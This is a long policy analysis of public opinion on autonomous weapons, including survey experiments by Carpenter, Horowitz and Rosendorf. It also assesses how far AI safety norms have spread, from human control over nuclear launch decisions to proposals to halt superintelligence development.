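Groups that want such laws paid for the last two polls, and the main questions were about safety and didn't mention what a country might lose by acting alone. British ministers object to a law mainly because companies might withhold their best models. A poll that put this objection to people would better test how firm the 60 percent is. Gallup's question did mention a drawback, slower progress, and most Americans accepted it.

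### Rivals, troops and the "public conscience"

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to groups that read slightly different texts. One group might read only that the army is considering an autonomous weapon, while another also reads that a rival already has it. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the extra information. This avoids the attribution problem that makes case histories difficult, but only for opinions about an imaginary situation.

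The experiments on autonomous weapons grew out of a legal argument. The Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the law of war has no specific rule. Campaigners say that autonomous weapons offend this conscience. Charli Carpenter tested the claim in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* reports that 55 percent opposed such weapons and 53 percent supported the campaign for a ban.

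Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive, suspected that public opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context. In two survey experiments published in 2016, he told some Americans that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and others that the weapons would protect American troops. Without such information, 48 percent were opposed and 38 percent in favour. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly among those told about foreign competition, and those told about protecting troops were much more willing to use them.

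In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but none to fear them. None of his scenarios included a weapon malfunctioning or killing civilians. She argued that he had measured how far people would depart from their conscience when an expert invited them to. She thought researchers should instead ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers.

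Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had left out harmful scenarios because Carpenter had shown that people started out opposed, and he wanted to test how firm that opposition was. He also noted that most people know little about the subject, so politicians and campaigners would shape their views once a public debate began.

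Carpenter's neutral question is the better measure of what people think now, while Horowitz's experiments are a better guide to how they might respond if a government asked for autonomous weapons and said that China had them. But campaigners would answer back in a real debate, so an experiment that presents only one side probably exaggerates how many people would change their minds.

Later polls have found much the same effect of rivalry. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 American poll in which support rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were developing such weapons. Gallup's more recent figures, in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, are even less favourable to campaigners. Americans opposed developing the weapons by 48 percent to 39, but favoured it by 53 percent to 32 if other nations developed them first.

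The rise was 15 points in the older poll and 14 in Gallup's, which suggests the reaction is stable. It also means a majority of Americans accept the reasoning their government gives in Geneva. In the earlier inequality, a rival's weapons raise M, the military value of refusing a ban, and lower P, the political cost of refusing.

### The machine's error rate

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tried to separate two motives for disliking autonomous weapons. Better technology could win over people who mainly expect the weapons to hit civilians, but it probably wouldn't persuade those who think it wrong for any machine to decide to kill.

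Respondents read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone flown by a human pilot or with one whose software would choose the target. Given no further information, 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone.

Other groups also read how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When the risk was equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds rose another tenfold. From a baseline of 7 percent, these ratios imply that about 13 percent chose the autonomous drone at equal risk and about 60 percent when it was modestly safer. A larger safety advantage had no clear further effect, so roughly a third of the group preferred a human pilot regardless of the risk to civilians.

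Most Americans apparently assume that an autonomous drone is more likely than a piloted one to pick the wrong target. In a separate survey of 300 people, the average guess was a 55 percent risk for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

Accountability mattered less than campaigners might expect. Respondents who were told that officers would answer for unlawful deaths were no more willing to use the autonomous drone than those who were not. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, most thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. There was only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed to autonomous drones.

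These results complicate Rosert and Sauer's advice to talk less about civilian deaths and more about dignity, because it was the error rate that changed Americans' views. When Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons, two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill and fewer than half mentioned technical failures. People may therefore give a moral reason for a view that depends partly on the error rate.

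*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. It argues that the stability of a person's view depends on the strength of their moral conviction and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its likely results. If this is right, the third of respondents who still wanted a pilot may be the campaign's reliable supporters, and the rest could change sides if the weapons worked well.

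The pattern also holds outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana, Anja Dahlmann and colleagues, repeated the experiment in Brazil, China, Germany and the United States. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a February 2026 summary from Peace Research Center Prague. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were in the nine-country survey.

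### The effect of science fiction

Solovyeva and Hynek blamed the campaign for frightening people with images of murderous robots. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had already tested a similar claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They called the weapons "killer robots" for some respondents and used a neutral name for others. They also asked respondents which robot films and television series they had seen, putting this question to half the sample before the questions about the weapons and to the other half afterwards.

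Neither the coalition's name nor the reminder of the films changed opinion in the sample as a whole, the researchers report in Good Authority, a political science site. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition, but they were a small minority. The name therefore probably did not create the public's dislike of these weapons. The experiment cannot show how diplomats, the audience Solovyeva and Hynek cared about more, reacted to the name.

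### Criticism from abroad

The next studies concern human rights and climate policy, so applying them to AI requires inference. They are relevant to the boomerang model, which assumes that outside pressure helps critics at home. Such pressure can also let a government portray its critics as serving a hostile power.

In work published in 2019, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist who studies China, found that Chinese state media sometimes report foreign criticism of China's human rights record, and are more willing to do so when it comes from a rival, especially the United States. In a survey experiment, Chinese respondents who read American criticism of women's rights in China became less inclined to think that conditions needed to improve, which gives the party a reason to pass on such criticism.

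In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman explains why governments still shame one another. A government loses little by criticising a rival and pleases voters at home, even if the rival becomes more resistant. Criticising a friend puts a useful relationship at risk, so governments do it less, though the friend has more reason to listen. She and Erik Voeten tested part of this in 2018 with records from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states comment on one another's human rights. States criticised their strategic partners less harshly, but they accepted recommendations from partners more often than very similar ones from other states. The study was not an experiment, and partners' recommendations may have been accepted more often because partners knew which requests would be welcome.

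Foreign criticism does not always backfire. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported in 2022 that Americans' support for complying with the Paris climate agreement rose when they read of other countries criticising the United States for breaking its commitments under it. The United States had accepted those commitments, whereas American criticism of China over women's rights was unsolicited. A backlash seems most likely when the critic is a rival, the criticism sounds like an attack on the nation, and the government controls how people hear about it.

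China and Russia meet all these conditions on autonomous weapons. Chinese newspapers could easily present criticism from Human Rights Watch, which is based in New York, as American. A complaint from Brazil or Pakistan would be harder to dismiss. Likewise, few Americans are likely to have become keener on limits when the Chinese defence ministry criticised the Pentagon in March 2026 for wanting unrestricted use of AI. The findings suggest that exposed democracies such as Israel and South Korea would take criticism from Washington more seriously than criticism from campaigners, but Washington agrees with Israel about the treaty.

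### Why opinion may not become policy

Politicians give some weight to public opinion on war. Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis and varied what they said about the public's view. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected to suffer politically for going against it. But unlike a decision to go to war, which is in the news for weeks, a rule about target selection hardly ever gets coverage.

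The main obstacle is probably that few voters care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote. Most Britons in an Ipsos survey opposed autonomous weapons, yet the October 2026 petition for a treaty drew very few signatures in its first weeks.

Secrecy makes this worse, because voters cannot object to a Pentagon approval they never hear about. Party discipline matters more in parliamentary systems. A British government with a majority can ignore its own MPs who sign letters about superintelligence, because that concern will rarely lead them to vote against the government on anything important.

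In both China and Russia, about six in ten respondents to an Ipsos survey opposed autonomous weapons. Citizens there cannot remove a government that ignores them, and no mechanism ties the army's plans to public opinion. Leaders still watch public opinion for signs of unrest, but there is no evidence that autonomous weapons have ever caused any.

There is least evidence on several of the countries that matter most. All the experiments on autonomous weapons described above took place in the United States, Brazil, China or Germany. For Israel, Russia and South Korea there are only the Ipsos polls, with about 500 people in each. For India there are the Ipsos polls and a 2022 survey reported in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024), which also covered France, Japan and the United States. Neither Ipsos nor Jungherr and colleagues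 surveyed Ukraine, where people know these weapons best, or Pakistan and Austria, whose governments have done most to call for a ban.

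## Which AI safety norms have spread and which could

A norm can spread even when public pressure is weak, because governments also copy one another and sometimes reach agreements with rivals. Six AI safety norms have spread to very different extents. Four nuclear powers have promised that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, while no government has accepted a halt to developing superintelligence.

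| Norm | Who has accepted it | Legal force | Cost to an exposed leader | Can outsiders check? | Who carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision over nuclear use | United States, China, Britain, France | Political statements | Very low | Hardly | Officials |
| Human control of autonomous weapons | About 100 governments want binding rules; military powers accept vaguer wording | No specific treaty | High | Poorly | Advocates |
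| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Most leading companies, the EU, California, New York | Law in some places | Low | Partly | Companies, then advocates and legislators |
| Outside testing of models | Several companies and governments | Mostly voluntary | Medium | Yes, if testers get access | Officials and companies |
| Agreed red lines | The EU, for some uses | No international agreement | Depends on the line | Depends on the line | Scientists and advocates |
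| Halt to superintelligence | No government | None | Very high | Not yet | Advocates |

The ratings are judgements of how much a security-exposed technology leader, such as the United States, China or Israel, would give up by adopting each norm. Advocates promoted the norms that required giving up the most, and officials and companies promoted those that required less. Campaigners take on the harder cases because they have little reason to press for something governments already want. A simple count of successes would therefore underrate their ability to spread norms compared with that of officials.

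### Human decision over nuclear use

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Less than a year after the Lima meeting, the idea divided the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which approved a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association.

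| | US-China statement, 2024 | First Committee resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Command, control and communications systems as a whole |
| What governments should do next | Nothing specified | Publish policies and doctrines, and inform international meetings about them |
| Setting | A meeting of two presidents | A UN debate on nuclear disarmament |
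| Result | Both agreed | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstaining |

The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' list of opponents includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Of the two governments behind the Lima statement, the United States voted against the text and China did not.

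The difference in scope explains part of this. A president who makes the final decision may still depend on software that detects incoming missiles, estimates the damage and suggests a response. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of all these systems. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission. The commander was talking about data analysis, but Kimball fears that AI's speed could weaken oversight of both nuclear plans and the decisions based on them.

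But scope cannot be the whole explanation. In *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, repeated the three countries' commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Early-warning software informs such decisions, so their wording is nearly as broad as Mexico's. Their stated objection was that the resolution contained too little about the benefits of AI. Australia raised much the same objection but supported the resolution, according to a machine-generated transcript (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). Japan abstained, citing the balance between opportunity and risk (NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025)).

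Mexico told the committee that the resolution would create no new mechanism and add nothing to the UN budget, but it did want nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines showing how they keep these systems under human control. A government would then have to answer other countries' questions about its own published commitments. The resolution began by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Britain, France and the United States declined to support several other disarmament resolutions in the same set. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

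The change of American president between the two texts probably mattered too, but it cannot explain the British and French votes. At least three of the opponents accept the norm against letting machines launch nuclear weapons but object to this way of supervising it.

An exposed leader gives up very little by accepting the norm, since no president wants software to start a nuclear war on its own. M is close to zero in the earlier inequality, so a government can accept the norm even if it expects its rivals to cheat. The main exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union prepared for such an attack by building Perimeter, a system that would reportedly have let a few officers in a bunker launch the remaining missiles.

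Outsiders can hardly check any of this, because the software and procedures are among a state's best-kept secrets. Officials spread the norm, though arms control experts had argued for it for years. The resolution names only four governments that have made such a declaration and urges the rest to follow. Russia is the most important government not on that list, and it seems more likely to commit through a statement in its own words, agreed with Washington or Beijing, than through another UN vote.

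### Human control of autonomous weapons

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is wide but hard to count. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that 130 countries have expressed support, while the coalition counted 98 at the Review Conference that November. Both numbers are far above the third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to reach its tipping point, but the military powers have not followed. A treaty would deprive them of weapons that resist jamming, and inspectors would struggle to check the weapons' software.

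The United States has preferred a voluntary text that it wrote itself, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. Endorsing states promise to review weapons for legality, test systems throughout their lives, train their users, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France and South Korea but not China, India or Russia. The Pentagon had to change almost nothing, because its own directive already required most of this. The first version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear use, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 left this out.

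The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, were meant to reach further. Companies, academics and campaigners attend as well as governments. SIPRI notes that REAIM has no authority to make law. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

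Support for the REAIM texts fell as they became more specific, which suggests that governments had endorsed the early ones because they were vague. The other obvious cause is the Trump administration's hostility to international rules on AI. In its *Explanation of vote* on a companion resolution about military AI in autumn 2025, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" but welcomed engagement outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, so opposition to UN control does not explain why the United States stayed out a few months later.

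Rivals may find it easier to agree in private. On 20 November 2026, hours before the Geneva conference ended without a mandate for treaty negotiations, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

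On Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. But "involved" is much weaker than "control". An officer who spends a few seconds approving a target chosen by software is involved, so both armies could say they already comply. That two presidents felt the need to agree on this at all would be a small success for campaigners, though nobody has shown that campaigners caused it.

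### Norms formed by practice

The most important norms may come from military practice rather than from treaties and declarations. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, define norms broadly as standards of what is appropriate, and argue that armies can create them by regularly using weapons in certain ways, even if nobody intends to or writes anything down. Engineers add one automated function at a time, soldiers get used to it, and after some years people regard the result as normal. By the time diplomats agree on a rule, it may do little more than describe what armies already do.

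Bode and Huelss's main example is the armed drone. No treaty bans drones as a category, so the law concerns how armies use them. A few states used drones to kill suspected militants far from any battlefield and justified this with new interpretations of self-defence. As they did so, some governments that would earlier have found targeted killing harder to defend came to see it as acceptable. Bode and Huelss think states now agree less on what the law on the use of force requires.

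The same could happen to human control. Pilots in Ukraine routinely let software steer a drone through the last part of its flight, and an officer using Israel's Lavender program reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking some names. If armies come to regard that as sufficient control, "human control" in a later treaty may mean no more than that. Campaigners therefore have good reason to insist on specific limits, such as how long a weapon may search and over what area.

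One difficulty with the argument is that common practice doesn't always produce approval. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and governments banned its use in 1925. Landmines were standard equipment for decades before the campaign against them. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that states restricted submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons after using them, and banned blinding lasers before any army had them in wide use. Using a weapon can therefore lead to a rule against it, usually when many people can see the injuries.

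It is also hard to tell a norm from a habit. The best evidence is probably how officials talk. An army that hides or denies what it does still recognises the older norm, while one that openly defends a 20-second check is proposing a new one. Israel's army played down Lavender's role, which suggests that in 2024 it did not want to defend letting software choose targets.

### Safety frameworks and outside testing

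Norms for the companies that build frontier models have spread by a different route, from company policies to law. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 describing which dangerous abilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, at an AI safety summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish similar policies. California's SB 53 then required the largest developers to do so. Since August 2025, the EU has required companies with the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

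An exposed leader gives up little by accepting these duties. Publishing a framework reveals few technical secrets and slows no weapon, and the EU's law exempts military systems. The public can read the framework and see whether the company has changed it, but usually cannot tell whether engineers followed it. Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a regulator learns only what the company has noticed and decided to report.

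Incident reporting is the company norm most likely to spread between rival governments. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971 when, despite their deep distrust, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Warning the other side protected the country that gave the warning, because it made mistaken retaliation less likely. AI incidents are somewhat different, because reporting one may reveal a weakness in a government's systems, and a government may be tempted to stay silent if it thinks the danger won't spread beyond its borders.

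Outside testing is a greater burden on a company because testers need access to a model before its release, which can delay the launch and increases the risk of a leak. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models under voluntary agreements. California legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 before passing it. The EU goes further on paper, with a code of practice accompanying its AI Act that calls for independent evaluators in many cases.

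China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The assessment mostly covers political content, so it is poor evidence that China has accepted the norm that campaigners want. But it has accustomed Chinese companies to having officials examine a model before release, and the government could add tests for dangerous abilities without creating a new procedure.

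Testing is easier to verify than the other norms because running the test is itself the verification, but that holds only for people who trust the tester. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's institute examine its best models. The norm could most plausibly spread if each government tested at home and the institutes agreed on methods. A network of testing institutes began work along these lines in November 2024, without China. A shared method would not prove that a rival had reported its results honestly, but it would make it harder for companies to complain that every country wanted a different test.

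### Red lines and superintelligence

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, presented it at the UN General Assembly. Its organisers, who included a French AI safety centre, deliberately left the list to governments, but they suggested examples such as mass surveillance, AI control of nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission.

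The American government answered within two days, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. He was speaking about global governance in general and did not address the proposed lines individually. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

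Red lines vary too much in how hard they are for governments to accept to share a single rating. The United States, China, Britain and France have already accepted one against AI making the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require them to give up a great deal. Lines against AI helping terrorists make biological weapons should be relatively easy to accept, since almost all governments have renounced such weapons and fear others getting them. The EU's legal red lines, such as its ban on scoring citizens' behaviour, concern particular uses of AI. Lines based on what a model can do, such as copying itself, would need agreed tests to show when a developer had crossed them, so they may have to wait until outside testing is more widespread.

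A month after the red lines appeal, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. No government adopted the demand. The British government rejected a bill for a similar ban in September 2026, and a similar American bill has little chance of passing.

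The U.S. and Chinese governments have adopted the term "super intelligence", and planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the dialogue may cover any kind of AI, and its name does not imply a halt. Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control" (Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

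A halt would require the largest sacrifice of the six norms as long as leaders believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Verification also matters most for a halt, because a rival that cheated might gain that advantage. Inspectors could find large data centres from their buildings and power use, and could in principle monitor the chips inside. No such inspections exist. A limit on computing power would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

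Campaigners for a halt can argue, as opponents of autonomous weapons cannot, that superintelligence would escape its owner's control and that winning the race would be worthless or fatal. Leaders who accepted this argument would have a smaller M in the inequality. They give up little by accepting the nuclear norm for the same reason, since they do not want a machine to act against their wishes. If Trump and Xi both came to believe the argument, they might want a halt without public pressure, though each would still have to be convinced that the other believed it too. Evidence from tests and incidents is more likely to persuade them than signatures are.

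### UN bodies on civilian AI

The UN has made more progress on discussing civilian AI than on restraining it. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises research, but it may not prescribe policy and has no power to examine a company's models. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

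In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The mild text affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and said that human rights must be respected throughout an AI system's life. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, Kommersant reports, and the full Assembly was to consider it in December.

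The objections had little to do with safety. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. New Zealand had just co-sponsored the proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it did not object to international rules on AI as such. On the other side, Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the second Global Dialogue.

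The vote is therefore better evidence of which states trust Russia as a sponsor and which feel left out of AI than of which norms they accept. In the nuclear vote of 2025, too, some governments opposed a text whose central idea they shared. The scientific panel has a better chance of affecting safety norms, though slowly, if governments that distrust both American companies and Chinese officials come to rely on its account of what the models can do.

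### A treaty without the major powers

After the failure in Geneva, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may have to choose between waiting for the military powers and going ahead without them. Stop Killer Robots had argued in August 2026 that states which still value international law must act even if others refuse. A treaty written without the objectors could be stronger. It could ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the Geneva draft does not do.

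The Red Cross (ICRC) paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* warns that armed groups and criminals will acquire these weapons too, and that the risks will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them widely. The Red Cross also expects clear rules to save manufacturers from costly redesigns. It was asking for a protocol within the CCW, but its warning about delay applies equally to a treaty outside it. If Bode and Huelss are right, each year of delay also lets armies decide in practice what human control means.

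The coalition identified a procedure that could start negotiations despite Russian objections. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who must call a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree. Supporters probably have the votes to open a conference, but states have read the same article as requiring consensus to adopt a new protocol, so Russia might still block adoption. A treaty negotiated in the General Assembly, or at a separate conference as the landmine treaty was, would avoid that risk.

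SIPRI argues for patience with the CCW. An agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect, and parallel processes could duplicate work or produce incompatible rules. Moving the talks elsewhere might not help, because the same rivalries would continue in the new forum. The CCW is also one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control, and they might take it less seriously if the treaty's supporters left.

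The nuclear ban treaty is a discouraging example. Seventy-five countries have joined it, and on 4 December 2026 they called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026). Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign behind the treaty, argued that the conference had still influenced them, because Britain had just opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans and France had extended compensation for victims of its tests. But veterans and victims had campaigned for such measures at home for years, and neither government gave up any nuclear weapons.

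A treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve somewhat more than a ban on nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a ban that none of them joins covers no state that could use such weapons. Dozens of armies could soon buy autonomous drones, and many of their governments say they want binding rules. A treaty could keep those armies from buying the worst types and discourage companies in member states from supplying parts. The record on landmines and cluster munitions suggests it would do little to restrain Russia or the United States in a major war.

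A treaty's value would depend heavily on whether states between the two camps join. These states, such as Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, build or use advanced weapons and have not ruled out new rules. They are more likely to join if they have already helped to write the text. This is a reason to work through the Geneva group until its mandate ends in 2028, then take the draft elsewhere if Russia or the United States still refuses to make it binding. However, waiting gives armies two more years in which the way they use these weapons can settle the question. Supporters could reduce that risk by adopting the draft's limits in their own military doctrine now, which requires no one else's consent.
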